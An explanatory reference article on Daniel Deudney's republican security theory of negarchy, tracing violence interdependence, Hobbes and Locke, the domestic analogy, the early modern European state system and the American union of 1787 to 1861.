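# Negarchy: security through mutual restraint without a world sovereign

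## What violence interdependence and negarchy mean

Negarchy is a form of political order in which the members restrain one another and any institutions they share, so that no one goes unchecked or rules the rest. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney introduced the word in the 1990s and made it central to a general theory of security in his book *Bounding Power* (2007). He calls it republican security theory because he assembles it from the ideas of people who lived in republics or wrote about them, from the Greek city-states through the founding of the United States to the nuclear age. The members of a negarchy can be the citizens of a town or the states of the world. Deudney cares most about states, which have no government above them and some of which can now destroy one another within hours.

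Many people who take that danger seriously conclude that states need a single ruler over them. Some concluded this about the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and others do today about advanced artificial intelligence. Deudney agrees that states cannot safely go on as they are, but he rejects a single ruler as the solution. He calls his alternative negarchy.

### Hobbes's choice and Deudney's two claims

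The argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. Hobbes asked what life would be like without government. He reasoned that people are close to equal in their ability to kill, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Even the strong are therefore unsafe, and everyone has reason to fear everyone else and often to strike first. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to transfer their right to use force to one sovereign, powerful enough to frighten them into keeping the peace.

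Hobbes also insisted that nobody may share the sovereign's power or check it. In *The Philadelphian system*, an article on the early American union, Deudney (1995) treats Hobbes's statement that there "cannot be a mixed state" as a plain error. But Hobbes had a decent reason for it. If a court can punish the sovereign, the court is the real sovereign, and something must check the court in turn. The chain either goes on forever or stops at somebody whom nobody checks. Any theory of mutual restraint has to address this argument.

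John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, thought an absolute ruler could be more dangerous than the anarchy he was meant to end. In a passage that Deudney's article quotes, Locke argues that a person exposed to one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate men. Separate men get in each other's way, while a commander can send all of them against the same people, whom Hobbes has already asked to give up their weapons. The Soviet government used this kind of power in 1937 and 1938, when it shot some 680,000 of its own people with no foreign army on its soil.

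Deudney agrees with Hobbes that anarchy is incompatible with security wherever the actors can do each other quick and overwhelming harm. Anarchy here means only that no authority stands above the actors, so an anarchy can be orderly and stay calm for decades. Deudney also agrees with Locke that hierarchy threatens security. In a hierarchy, one authority commands, and those below cannot effectively restrain it. Such a government can endanger its subjects as badly as the lack of any government.

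In the first chapter of *Bounding Power*, excerpted in the blog post *Deudney: Bounding Power* (2008), Deudney calls anarchy and hierarchy "fundamentally alike" because neither adequately restrains violence against the human body. He uses "security" to mean only the restraint of such violence. He grants that political life has other purposes, but sets them aside to ask what keeps people from violent death.

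The two dangers also reinforce each other. João Vargas (2007), in a review of *Bounding Power*, highlights one of Deudney's gloomier predictions: if states fail to bring weapons of mass destruction under some international control, free societies will have to build up hierarchical governments at home to protect themselves. They would then lose much of their liberty even if the weapons were never used.

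### Four degrees of violence interdependence

Violence interdependence is Deudney's term for how much actors can harm one another by force, given geography and technology. In the interview *Theory Talk #60*, he grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense, and says that the consequences of anarchy depend on the grade. The examples below are not his.

| Degree | Example | Life without a common government |
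|---|---|---|
| Absent | The Inca and the Ming Chinese, neither of whom knew that the other existed | Harmless, since neither can reach the other |
| Weak | Peoples on two sides of a mountain range who raid each other in summer | Second anarchy: dangerous but survivable |
| Strong | Neighbouring kingdoms with artillery and standing armies | Second anarchy: wars are serious, but there is usually time to resist |
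| Intense | Hobbes's individuals within a knife's reach of each other; states with nuclear missiles | First anarchy: no security |

The grade of violence interdependence depends in part on geography (distance and terrain) combined with technology (destructive power and speed). An army on foot that covers 20 kilometres a day needs a month to reach a capital 600 kilometres away, and longer if there are mountains in between. A ballistic missile crosses from one continent to another in about half an hour, whatever the terrain. *Geopolitics as theory* (Deudney, 2000) lays out the material side of the theory. Deudney calls this combination of geography and technology the "forces of destruction", a term deliberately modelled on Marx's forces of production, and measures it by the volume of violence available and its velocity.

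First anarchy, then, is anarchy with intense violence interdependence, and Deudney holds it to be incompatible with security. Second anarchy is anarchy with weak or strong violence interdependence. It can be nasty, and people die in it, but actors can live through it without a common government. (The numbering is easy to trip over: *first* anarchy is the worse one.)

This difference of degree becomes a difference of kind mostly because it removes the time to respond and the chance to recover from error. When an attack takes weeks to prepare and weeks to arrive, the victim can see it coming, call up troops, find allies, give ground and fight on. A government that misjudges its neighbour may lose a province, but it survives and can learn from the mistake. None of this is possible when an attack takes minutes and destroys everything that matters, and a false alarm may be enough to start a war.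 Each side knows this about the other, so each has to worry about what the other might do out of fear as well as ambition.

The grade can also change while everyone's politics stays the same. In Vargas's example, a political unit big enough to keep its people safe in the age of the bow and arrow is too small once gunpowder arrives. Neighbours who could previously ignore each other now need a common government to stay safe, unless they are very lucky. Deudney reads the history of political thought as a series of responses to this process, in which the area that needs some common government keeps growing. He argues that nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole planet.

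In the Theory Talks interview, Deudney says the two main schools of international relations both now overlook interdependence *in violence*. Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because nobody else will, write about violence, but in their recent theories they treat anarchy as if it worked the same way at any level of destructive power. Liberals write a great deal about interdependence, but they mean trade and institutions. Deudney singles out Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the late twentieth century, for developing Hobbes's ideas about anarchy brilliantly but leaving out violence interdependence.

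The scale has no units, and the border between strong and intense is a matter of judgement. This invites a circular argument in which interdependence is called intense whenever anarchy ends in ruin and merely strong whenever anarchy proves survivable. To avoid this, one has to grade a situation by its weapons and distances before looking at the outcome. Nuclear weapons then become a real test of the theory. Their volume and velocity make interdependence intense by any reading, yet states have lived with them since 1945 without a common government and without a nuclear war after that year. Deudney can reply that first anarchy makes catastrophe likely without determining when it will happen. That is fair, but it also means that a few decades without catastrophe are only weak evidence for or against the theory.

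### A triangle, not a line

Deudney objects to the way political scientists often place forms of order on a line from pure anarchy to pure hierarchy. The line measures only how much authority the centre has, so it has no place for restraint. A decaying empire whose governors obey the emperor about half the time falls in the middle, and so does a federation with courts, elections and divided control of the army, though the two have almost nothing in common. The empire is a terrible place to live because nothing restrains the governors when they ignore the emperor, or the emperor when they obey him.

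Deudney draws a triangle with anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy at its corners. Negarchy gets its name from negating the other two, and its distinguishing feature is mutual restraints strong enough to give the whole its order. An actual political system can lie anywhere inside the triangle. Deudney speaks of structures that are "nearly completely" negarchical, so the corners are extremes and few real cases will sit exactly on one. The scheme applies at any scale, so a republic is a negarchy of citizens and offices, and a union of republics is a negarchy of states.

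Deudney took time to arrive at the triangle. His 1995 article describes negarchy as an "intermediary structure", which suggests a point on a line between anarchy and hierarchy, and some readers still picture it that way. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, explains republicanism as a way of combining different degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life. This natural reading misses the main point, which is that negarchy restrains whoever holds the weapons. Weakening a state or strengthening a league could produce a blend of anarchy and hierarchy, but neither step creates that restraint.

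The triangle also suggests an answer to Hobbes's regress. Hobbes imagined each checker standing above the last, but checkers can also restrain one another in a circle. A legislature controls the army's money, courts strike down the legislature's acts, an elected executive appoints the judges, voters remove the executive, and none of them stands above all the others. Deudney calls this "balances all the way up and down" in the chapter the blog post excerpts.

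Hobbes might reply that a ring can deadlock, and that when it breaks the result is civil war. This objection has some merit, because legal powers to block and punish work only if the people who hold them are willing to use them and the people subject to them are willing to comply. John J. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, complains of the book's "strange indifference to culture", and the complaint applies here. A constitution copied word for word into a country where officers obey whoever pays them would restrain very little. Deudney's theory is about structures, and it explains less about the origin of the habits that make people honour them.

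### Two ways of using force for protection

Deudney traces structures to what he calls modes of protection, the routine practices through which people try to keep themselves safe from violence. He describes two such modes.

In the real-state mode, a government concentrates weapons under its control, keeps them ready, and uses or threatens to use them against enemies abroad and rebels at home. In the 2000 article's terms, this is asymmetrical binding, in which one party restrains the others but remains unrestrained itself. Repeated over time, it produces hierarchy inside each state and anarchy between states.

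By contrast, the practices of the federal-republican mode take weapons out of readiness, slow their use and divide control over them among several actors. Deudney calls these practices demobilisation, deceleration and deconcentration. Through co-binding, each party accepts limits in return for limits on the others, and the resulting structures are republics and unions of states. Arms control is his usual example of this mode between states.

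Deudney claims that each mode works in one kind of material world and fails in the other, so the federal-republican mode is not always better. Where violence is scarce and slow, a state can protect its people by concentrating force, because it gathers enough to stop an invader but not enough to end civilisation if somebody blunders. Concentrating force makes everyone less safe where violence is abundant and fast. Gathering more weapons no longer keeps the enemy's weapons out, and keeping them on alert leaves less time to catch a mistake. He argues that security in these conditions comes from having fewer weapons ready and requiring more people's consent to use them.

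The 2000 article adds the converse, that federal-republican practices should fail in a slow, violence-poor world. Ancient history gives this some support. Vargas summarises what Deudney calls the iron laws of the republican city-state. Such a city had to be small for its people to govern it, but its size made it easy to conquer. If it conquered its neighbours to make itself safe, as Rome did, it needed a standing army in place of a citizen militia, and the army eventually overthrew the republic. Geography helped Venice, Holland and England escape this pattern because they could rely on fleets, which can keep out invaders but are not much use for putting down citizens.

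The American union fits the prediction less well. Deudney treats it as the great historical example of negarchy among states, yet it began in 1787, when the fastest weapons moved by horse and sail. If real-state practices suit a slow world, a union built on federal-republican practices should have been in trouble from the start. Deudney says the union owed something to the particular conditions of its time and place, and the ocean between it and the European powers is an obvious candidate. Anyone who uses the American case as evidence about a fast and heavily armed world has to explain why it applies there.

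### World government without a world state

Negarchy can include a government with real authority, so long as those it governs can restrain it. According to its publisher's summary, *Bounding Power* leads to the claim that "mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security". Even careful readers miss this, because the word negarchy sounds like a refusal of government. Vargas, for example, describes Deudney's goal as joint control of nuclear weapons by structures that would lack the characteristics of a world government, such as a monopoly of force. He describes the arrangement correctly but is wrong to suggest that it isn't a world government.

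In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview with Luis Cabrera of the World Government Research Network, Deudney (2016) says the confusion arises because people automatically associate a world government with a world state. A world state would be a nation-state enlarged to cover the planet, with authority and armed force held at the centre. Deudney instead envisions a growing set of mutual restraints backed by real authority, while the states involved reduce their nuclear forces and slow down the ones they keep. Cabrera mentions the book's idea that a global agency could hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons and release that part only under agreed conditions, so that neither a state nor the agency could launch them alone.

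Besides fearing what a world state might do to its subjects, Deudney has a practical reason for preferring negarchy. He argues that states formed in two ways: one group grew strong enough to conquer the others in its region, or several groups united against an outside threat. Nuclear weapons have ruled out conquest because they make it much easier to destroy an opponent than to subdue one, and the planet has no outside enemy to unite against. He calls this result perverse because the weapons that make it necessary to leave anarchy also block the usual way of leaving it.

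The argument gives good reason not to expect a world state, but much less reason to think the alternative is within reach. Inoguchi objects that *Bounding Power* never makes clear how the world would reach its new order without a good deal of violence and hierarchy, which the theory is meant to avoid. Deudney has also grown less hopeful. He once thought, as many did, that the shock of a nuclear attack would push states into reform, but by 2016 he considered it just as possible that it would set off more arms racing and more nuclear use.

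His use of the term "world government" is also somewhat problematic. In the same interview, he allows that anyone who studies international organisations is, in a broad sense, studying world government. In that sense the world already has a government, and the claim that security requires one is nearly empty. The claim has content only if "world government" means restraints that hold even when a powerful state wants to escape them.

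### Vulnerability is a condition, restraint is an arrangement

Two people who point loaded guns at each other are mutually vulnerable. Neither has agreed to anything, and only their guesses about what the other will do hold them back. If they unload the guns, lock the bullets in a box that needs two keys to open, and each take one key, they are under mutual restraint. People often confuse the two situations, especially when they talk about nuclear deterrence, where fear of retaliation does hold each side back.

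In Deudney's terms, mutual vulnerability is high violence interdependence. It describes the danger, and negarchy is his response to it. The distinction can be hard to draw because physical circumstances also restrain violence. Inoguchi's summary of the theory says that restraints may come from the material setting, such as a mountain range or the lack of advanced weapons, or people may have to construct them. A mountain range protects both sides without any agreement between them, but someone can end that protection by building a bomber, without breaking any rule.

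Deterrence has the same fault. It lasts only as long as each side believes it cannot escape retaliation, and a technical advance in one country, or just a rumour of one, can end that belief without anyone's consent. An arrangement is not dependable either, since governments cheat on treaties and withdraw from them, but it fails only when somebody breaks or leaves it, and inspections or a notice period give the others some chance of finding out before it is too late. Because of this difference, mutual vulnerability alone is no evidence that mutual restraint exists or is on its way.

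### What remains to be tested

*Bounding Power* impressed scholars with its reconstruction of a lost tradition. In a 2007 review, Charles Kupchan counted it among the most important recent works on international relations theory. Reconstructing a tradition does not show that it is correct, however, even if the tradition is old and coherent. Deudney told Cabrera in 2016 that the book reconstructed arguments and explicitly stopped short of extending them. The 2000 article presents the match between modes of protection and material conditions as a hypothesis. Deudney also told Theory Talks that the attempt to leave anarchy on a global scale has essentially no precedent, and that the best inherited theory offers little guidance on it.

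Historical cases and present proposals can supply part of the missing test if we ask the same questions about each. The five questions below were written for this reference, though they follow from Deudney's definitions.

1. **How much can the members harm one another, and how fast?** The answer gives the degree of violence interdependence, and one should settle it before looking at how the case turned out.
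2. **Who holds the means of force?** The members may each keep their own, a common authority may hold all of it, or several parties may each control a part that is useless without the rest.
3. **What binds the members?** It may be fear, geography, a treaty, a court, or the need for someone else's key. Only some of these are arrangements.
4. **What binds the common authority?** Where one exists, this is Locke's question about the man who commands 100,000. Where none exists, it becomes a question about the strongest member.
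5. **What happens when a member breaks the rules?** Someone has to notice, someone has to decide that it was a breach, and someone has to act, preferably without starting the war that the rules were there to prevent.

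## The European state system: why states could live without a sovereign

From about 1500 to 1900, Europe was divided among armed states with no ruler above them. They fought in most decades, but none controlled the whole continent for long. The Habsburgs and Louis XIV never did, and Napoleon held most of it for only a few years. If Hobbes's argument about people applied equally to states, these states should have destroyed one another or submitted to a common sovereign. Deudney's theory has to explain why they did neither.

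Europe's second anarchy was survivable but dangerous, and many states did not last. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Some disappeared through marriage and inheritance, and many of the rest through war. By most estimates, the Thirty Years' War alone killed at least 15 percent of the people in the German lands.

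### A republic of kings

Several eighteenth-century writers called this collection of states, most of them monarchies, a republic. Voltaire described Christian Europe as a great republic with several states in it, and Edward Gibbon used nearly the same words. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whose *Law of Nations* (1758) became a handbook for diplomats, called modern Europe "a kind of republic". The system reminded them of a republic because no member could give orders to all the rest. Deudney takes the phrase seriously and gives it a chapter in *Bounding Power*.

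Some of the restraint was physical. Rousseau, summarising a plan for perpetual peace by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, wrote that mountains, seas and rivers seemed to have settled the number and size of Europe's nations. The Pyrenees stand between France and Spain, the Alps close off Italy, and the sea surrounds Britain. An early modern army had to drag its guns along bad roads and find bread and fodder on the way. In 1704 the Duke of Marlborough marched from the Low Countries to the Danube, some 400 kilometres, in five weeks, and contemporaries thought this remarkably fast. On Deudney's scale, violence interdependence between such neighbours was strong at most, because they could do each other terrible harm, but only slowly.

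Because the Channel protected Britain, it could spend its money on a navy, which could blockade the continent but not occupy it. Britain could therefore help any coalition against the leading continental power, often by paying for its allies' armies, without being able to take that power's place. Rousseau saw something similar in the Holy Roman Empire, in central Europe. The Empire was large and populous enough to stop an invader, but its constitution divided power among so many princes that it could hardly conquer anybody.

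The balance of power also restrained states. Vattel defined it as an arrangement in which no one state can predominate and lay down the law to the others. It works when weaker states join forces against whichever state is becoming too strong. Each of them only has to fear the strongest state more than it dislikes its allies, so the arrangement doesn't depend on goodwill.

Law and diplomacy made the balance easier to run. Resident ambassadors reported on foreign courts and kept negotiations going during wars. Voltaire noted that Europeans respected ambassadors and did not enslave their prisoners. Hedley Bull's *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981) associates this view of Europe with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. Grotius and his successors thought that states without a common government could still form a society, with rules about why and how to fight and a shared interest in preserving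 the system.

It is hard to say how much each restraint contributed. Poland is only one case, but its fate suggests that geographical barriers mattered more than admirers of European diplomacy liked to think. Poland had ambassadors and treaties, but it lay on an open plain between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Between 1772 and 1795 these neighbours divided all of it among themselves in stages, bargaining over the shares so that none would gain too much on the others. This roughly preserved the balance between them but eliminated Poland. Coalitions can stop a single conqueror, but they don't protect a state from several who agree to divide it. The three could not have divided Britain this way, because none of them could have seized its share across the sea.

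So Europe was at best a partial negarchy. Its members had accepted few binding limits on their own armies, and the strongest was held back by the prospect of a coalition that might not form in time. Still, Europe's division had one benefit that a common sovereign would have removed. Gibbon pointed out that a person who angered a European ruler of his own day could flee to another country, while a Roman emperor's enemies had nowhere to go.

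### From persons to states

Hobbes thought relations between kings were the best evidence for his state of nature. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he concedes that individuals may never have lived that way all over the world, but he points to sovereigns, who keep guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries and watch one another like gladiators. David Singh Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), follows the historian Richard Tuck in suggesting that philosophers got the idea by seeing princes with nobody above them and imagining individuals in the same position.

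Later readers took the comparison in the opposite direction and used it to argue for a government over states. This is the domestic analogy. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People with no common power over them fear one another, and fear drives even the peaceful ones to fight.
2. They can escape only by submitting to a common power.
3. States have no common power over them, and they too arm and fear one another.
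4. States therefore have the same problem as those people.
5. States therefore need the same solution.

The fourth step is a diagnosis and the fifth is a prescription, and one can accept the diagnosis without the prescription. Grewal stresses that Hobbes did this. Hobbes repeatedly compared states with individuals when he described the danger, but he never proposed a sovereign over sovereigns.

Hidemi Suganami, who made the main study of the domestic analogy, quotes Bull's definition of it in *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy*. Bull's definition includes the prescription that states must stand in awe of a common power to live in peace, because individuals must. Suganami (1986) gives a looser definition in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*. It includes any argument that order between states depends on conditions similar to those within them, so that legal and political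 principles can be transferred from one to the other. This covers much more than arguments for a sovereign, since countries also keep order through courts, parliaments and constitutions.

Proposals based on the analogy therefore vary a good deal. Suganami's *The domestic analogy and world order proposals* finds five basic positions in the plans proposed since the early nineteenth century. One is a legal school, which uses what he calls the internationalist form of the analogy, in which states are the citizens and have their own law and courts. In the cosmopolitanist form, common institutions would govern individual people everywhere. He also identifies a diplomatic school, which objects to how, and how far, such plans have used the analogy.

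In Suganami's wide sense, Deudney's proposal is a domestic analogy too. Republics use restraints at home, such as divided control over armed force, and he recommends the same restraints between states. He objects to the version of the analogy that also brings in Hobbes's absolute sovereign.

### Why states are harder to kill than people

Hobbes supplied the first reason to doubt the analogy. Immediately after the passage about gladiators, he adds that sovereigns uphold "the Industry of their Subjects" by keeping up this warlike posture, so it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without government. A farmer in a kingdom with hostile neighbours can still expect to harvest the field he plants, which he could not expect without a government.

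Bull built on this remark in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*, presented in 1961 and published in 1966, and made the case again in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1979. The lecture observes that the same sovereign powers that make social life possible within states create anarchy between them. Even after complete disarmament, every state would still have forces to keep order at home, and those forces would then affect its relations with its neighbours. Few people would give up these forces to remove the danger they pose to other states.

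Bull also argues that states are less vulnerable than individuals. Hobbes's individuals are in danger because each can kill any other with one blow. Bull takes from Spinoza the observation that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep up a defence that does not depend on any one of its members. From Clausewitz he takes the observation that war always consists of separate blows, with time between them to reconsider, and that even a defeated state may recover. Prussia lost half its territory to Napoleon in 1807, but its troops marched into Paris seven years later.

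States are also unequally vulnerable. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have generally had less to fear than countries on a continent. Between the world wars, people called Canada a "fireproof house", a description that would not have fit Belgium. Hobbes's argument depends on people being nearly equal in their power to kill, so that even the strongest want a government. States lack that equality, and a great power may reasonably decide that it is safe enough without a government above it. This helps explain why anarchy lasts, but it does less to show that anarchy is tolerable for more vulnerable states such as Belgium.

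Grewal adds that states can find out what their neighbours are planning. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes calls intelligence the first requirement of defence, with fortifications and money second. A government with good spies has less reason to strike first on a guess than a lone individual, who can do little more than guess what others intend.

Scholars disagree about why Hobbes went no further. Some say that world government was impossible in his day. Grewal answers that any educated European knew about Rome and the emperors and popes who had claimed dominion over the whole earth, so Hobbes could certainly have imagined it. Grewal thinks Hobbes expected the right kind of state to solve both problems. In a well-ordered commonwealth, citizens would lose the fears and vanities that lead to war, and their government would see little profit in conquest, which Hobbes compared to gambling.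 Bull, however, finds no evidence that Hobbes believed one kind of government behaves better abroad than another.

Grewal has to piece together a theory that Hobbes mostly left implicit. The theory fits Hobbes's claim to have found a road to peace, but the outbreak of war in 1914 counts against it as an explanation of what keeps the peace. The governments that went to war that summer had kept order at home well enough.

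### When the comparison starts to hold

Most of the differences on Bull's list depend on weapons and distances. Clausewitz was right that no single blow could destroy a state, but he was writing about armies on foot. Spinoza says that a state never sleeps, but keeping constant watch only helps if the state has time to respond to an attack. Good spies are much more useful against an army that takes weeks to assemble than against one that is already prepared to attack.

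In Deudney's grading of violence interdependence, the domestic analogy fails while states are hard to destroy and gains force as they become easier to destroy. On this view, Bull described the Europe of Louis XIV correctly, and defenders of the analogy described a condition that states could reach later. Whether the analogy applies depends on how long an attack takes, how much it destroys and whether the victim could recover, rather than on whether a state resembles a person. The answer can differ between two regions in the same year.

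Vulnerability can also make people careful, so how far the analogy between states and Hobbes's individuals holds depends on the advantage of striking first as well as on how easily states can be destroyed. Hobbes's individuals strike first because a surprise blow removes the danger. If the victim could always hit back, each would have a good reason to wait. In a 1979 lecture, Bull asked whether nuclear weapons had put states in the position of Hobbes's individuals. He noted that many people drew the opposite conclusion, that the new vulnerability made anarchy more tolerable. In practice, he thought, fear had kept the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators without driving them toward a common government.

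### From the danger to the sovereign

Hobbes thought that individuals needed a sovereign to keep them safe and let them prosper through cooperation. Several writers have argued that if states have become as easy to kill as people, then states with nuclear weapons need a world government for similar reasons. Gregory Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) examines this reasoning, which he calls the Nuclear World Government Argument. Such arguments still appear, for example in Henrik Skaug Sætra's *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022).

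Hobbes argued that individuals need a sovereign both for safety and because they can hardly farm or trade without one. The second reason applies much less to states, which trade on an enormous scale and run a postal system together without a world government. The argument for a world sovereign therefore has to rest almost entirely on safety.

The need for safety justifies a sovereign only if four further premises hold. The first is that only a common government can prevent the catastrophe. The second is that this government must be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, with nobody able to check it. The third is that life under it would be less dangerous than the anarchy it replaces, and the fourth is that it can be established without the war it is meant to prevent. Violence interdependence, however intense, shows only that anarchy is dangerous, which supports none of these premises.

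The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts objections to a world government into three kinds: that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Someone who fully accepts the danger can still raise all three. Deudney argues that an unchecked sovereign is unnecessary because other structures can restrain violence. He also argues that it is undesirable, because an absolute ruler of the planet would be like Locke's man who commands 100,000 soldiers, but with no neighbouring states to restrain him.

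Bull points out an awkward consequence of Hobbes's remedy, taken at face value. Hobbes says that people may submit to a conqueror who can protect them once their own sovereign no longer can. His theory would give ordinary people no reason to resist a new Alexander who was about to conquer the world, and it does not count preserving the balance of power as a reason. By this logic, the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon would have been fighting, despite heavy losses, to prevent the common sovereign that Hobbes prescribed.

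Hobbes's argument also makes it hard to explain how a sovereign could come into being. The political scientist Michael Williams, whom Grewal quotes, notes that if distrust prevents states from making a contract, it should have prevented Hobbes's individuals from making one too. If the individuals could make one, states should be able to as well. It is therefore inconsistent to use Hobbes to prove both that a world government is needed and that it is impossible. This objection leaves open the possibility that states could agree on something weaker than a sovereign.

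### What railways and bombers did to the barriers

Between 1914 and 1945, industry weakened most of the restraints that eighteenth-century writers had admired. Deudney measures destructive power by its volume and velocity, and the volume grew first.

In August 1914 Germany used some 11,000 trains to send about three million men to its frontiers in roughly two weeks. Conscription and factories supplied the men and shells. Distance now gave states less protection and governments less time to think before a war. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia finished its slower mobilisation, so each day Germany waited while Russia mobilised made the plan less likely to work. This is close to Hobbes's reason for striking first. Historians still argue about whether the mobilisation timetables did more to cause the war or to hurry politicians who were willing to fight anyway.

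Once the armies met in 1914, the old pattern partly returned. Trenches and machine guns stopped the attackers, and France, which might have fallen in September, had four years to find more soldiers and allies. War was still a series of separate blows, as Clausewitz had described it, but each blow was now much heavier, and the war killed about nine million soldiers.

The aeroplane increased the speed at which states could attack one another. In 1934 Stanley Baldwin, soon to be British prime minister again, told the House of Commons that Britain's frontier was now the Rhine, not the white cliffs of Dover. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, even though the Channel kept the German army out. By the autumn of 1944, V-2 rockets were hitting London about five minutes after launch, and they arrived faster than sound, so sirens could not give a warning. The sea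 had made Britain a safe and useful member of the balance of power, but it no longer protected British cities. War on land could also be fast, as when Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

A realist can reply that the European state system survived both world wars. Each time, a coalition formed against the strongest state and won. France, Belgium, Norway and Poland all had governments and borders again after 1945, so even defeat by a modern army proved temporary, as Clausewitz would have expected. On this view, Europe shows that anarchy is robust even under industrial war, and the predictions of its ruin were wrong.

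The facts in this reply are right, but they concern the survival of states, while Deudney's theory is about the safety of people. By that measure the record is dreadful. Poland came back as a state, but it had lost nearly six million of its citizens, about one in six. Around half of them were Jews, most of whom the German occupiers murdered. Hobbes took consolation in the idea that rival sovereigns at least uphold the industry of their subjects, but by 1942 this was no longer true across most of the continent. A government with unchecked power over unarmed people did much of the killing, so the case supports Locke's fear of hierarchy as much as Hobbes's fear of anarchy.

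The rescue also came largely from outside. Britain held out, but Germany fell to the Soviet Union, at the edge of the old system, and the United States, across an ocean. After 1945 both powers kept troops in the middle of Europe, and the European states no longer balanced one another by themselves.

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a joint authority over French and German coal and steel, the materials of industrial war, so that neither country could easily arm against the other. Four more countries joined. This was co-binding in Deudney's sense, and it neither restored the balance of power nor created a sovereign. Grewal sees the domestic analogy behind European unification, and unification fits Suganami's broad definition of that analogy better than Bull's. France and West Germany have not fought since. But American troops and fear of the Soviet Union also gave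 them strong reasons not to fight, so the peace is only modest evidence that the coal and steel authority worked.

### A history from one end of the continent

Takashi Inoguchi objects that Deudney reconstructs a Western tradition and downplays similar ideas in the histories of many non-Western countries, though Inoguchi lists the North African historian Ibn Khaldun among the thinkers whom *Bounding Power* reinterprets. The objection matters more for the evidence than for the ideas, whose truth doesn't depend on where they came from. Many armed states in Europe survived without a sovereign, so evidence drawn mainly from Europe may make such survival look more likely than it is elsewhere.

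Ancient China also had a system of rival states, with alliances, envoys and large infantry armies. The system ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals. Qin did this with crossbows and foot soldiers, so intense violence interdependence cannot be the reason. A defender of Deudney could again point to geography: mountains and narrow passes shielded Qin, while much of the country to its east was open plain, and no island power was paying for coalitions against it. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the survival of Europe's states depend less on the slowness of their weapons and more on geography.

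The restraints of the European "republic" applied mainly among its members. They did not protect the Aztecs or Bengal, where the East India Company took control after a battle in 1757. The sea kept European armies out of Britain but did not protect India, which British soldiers reached by ship.

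## The American union of 1787 to 1861

Vattel called Europe a kind of republic only figuratively, but the thirteen American states tried to build an actual republic of states. Their union is Deudney's main historical example of negarchy, or order by mutual restraint, among states. He calls it the Philadelphian system, after the city where delegates drafted the Constitution in 1787. It lasted until the Civil War broke out in 1861.

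In *Binding sovereigns* (1996), Deudney contrasts the American union with the Westphalian system, the usual textbook picture of world politics, which combines hierarchy inside states with anarchy between them. *The Philadelphian system* argues that the union was not a state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, and was not a state system, because its members had too little autonomy. Virginia could hang a murderer and call out thousands of armed men, but it could not coin money or sign a treaty with France.

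Some historians share Deudney's reading of the Constitution as a settlement between states, but it is not the standard account. *The International Dimension of the Federal Constitution* (2014) surveys their work, above all David Hendrickson's *Peace Pact* (2003), and finds that this work has influenced histories of the following decades more than histories of the founding. Other scholars in the survey think the founders cared more about honouring their treaties and winning recognition from Europe.

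### War among the states, despotism at the centre

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay made the case for the union in the *Federalist* papers, 85 essays they wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win votes for ratification. They shared the pen name Publius, and Deudney treats them as one author.

Hamilton argued in the sixth Federalist essay that separate American states would fight each other. He pointed out that Athens and Carthage had often gone to war, although both were trading republics, the kind of state many people expected to live in peace. He added that there had been "almost as many popular as royal wars". The seventh essay lists what the states had to fight about, including western land, customs duties and the debts of the War of Independence. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had already killed each other over the Wyoming Valley, which both states claimed.

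The eighth essay connects these wars to despotism. If the states separated, Hamilton reasoned, the weaker ones would raise standing armies to make up for their size, and their neighbours would have to copy them. War would strengthen governors at the expense of legislatures. People who lived in constant alarm would come to depend on soldiers, and to be safer they would "run the risk of being less free". Britain had escaped this because it was an island. A union would give Americans similar protection, because the states would no longer need armies against each other.

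But a central government strong enough to keep the peace could become a despot. Publius had to take this fear seriously because it was the main objection of the Constitution's opponents. People also feared a government too weak to keep order. In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts, led by Daniel Shays, a retired officer, had shut down the courts, and the state's militia had refused to march against them. Madison addressed both fears in the fifty-first essay, where he wrote that a government must be able to control the governed and that its design must then "oblige it to control itself". Deudney complains that the most influential modern readers of the papers have treated them as a defence of property and missed this argument about security.

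Distance limited the danger the states posed to one another. In 1781 Washington's army needed more than five weeks to get from New York to Yorktown in Virginia, travelling part of the way by ship. On Deudney's scale, violence interdependence was therefore at most strong between neighbouring states, and weak between distant ones. The states could have survived as a second anarchy, as Europe's larger states had, but Hamilton argued that their freedom might not survive it. The American case therefore can't show that intense violence interdependence pushes states into union. It is better evidence on whether mutual restraint works once states have adopted it.

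### A sovereign that seldom acts

Hobbes had argued that any chain of checks must end in somebody whom nobody checks. Most European lawyers agreed that a country needs one supreme authority, and William Blackstone, whose books American lawyers studied, held that Britain's was Parliament. The Americans placed supreme authority in the people instead. Madison explained in Federalist No. 46 that the federal and state governments were different agents of the same people, who had given them different powers.

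An agent has only the powers its principal gives it, so Congress received a list of powers, including war, foreign trade and the currency, and the states or the people kept the rest. Within the federal government, the president could veto a bill, the Senate could refuse a treaty, and judges came to strike down laws. The people could change all this, but only through an amendment, which normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states. Deudney calls such a public "recessed", meaning that it has the final say but rarely uses it, so it can hardly tyrannise anyone from day to day.

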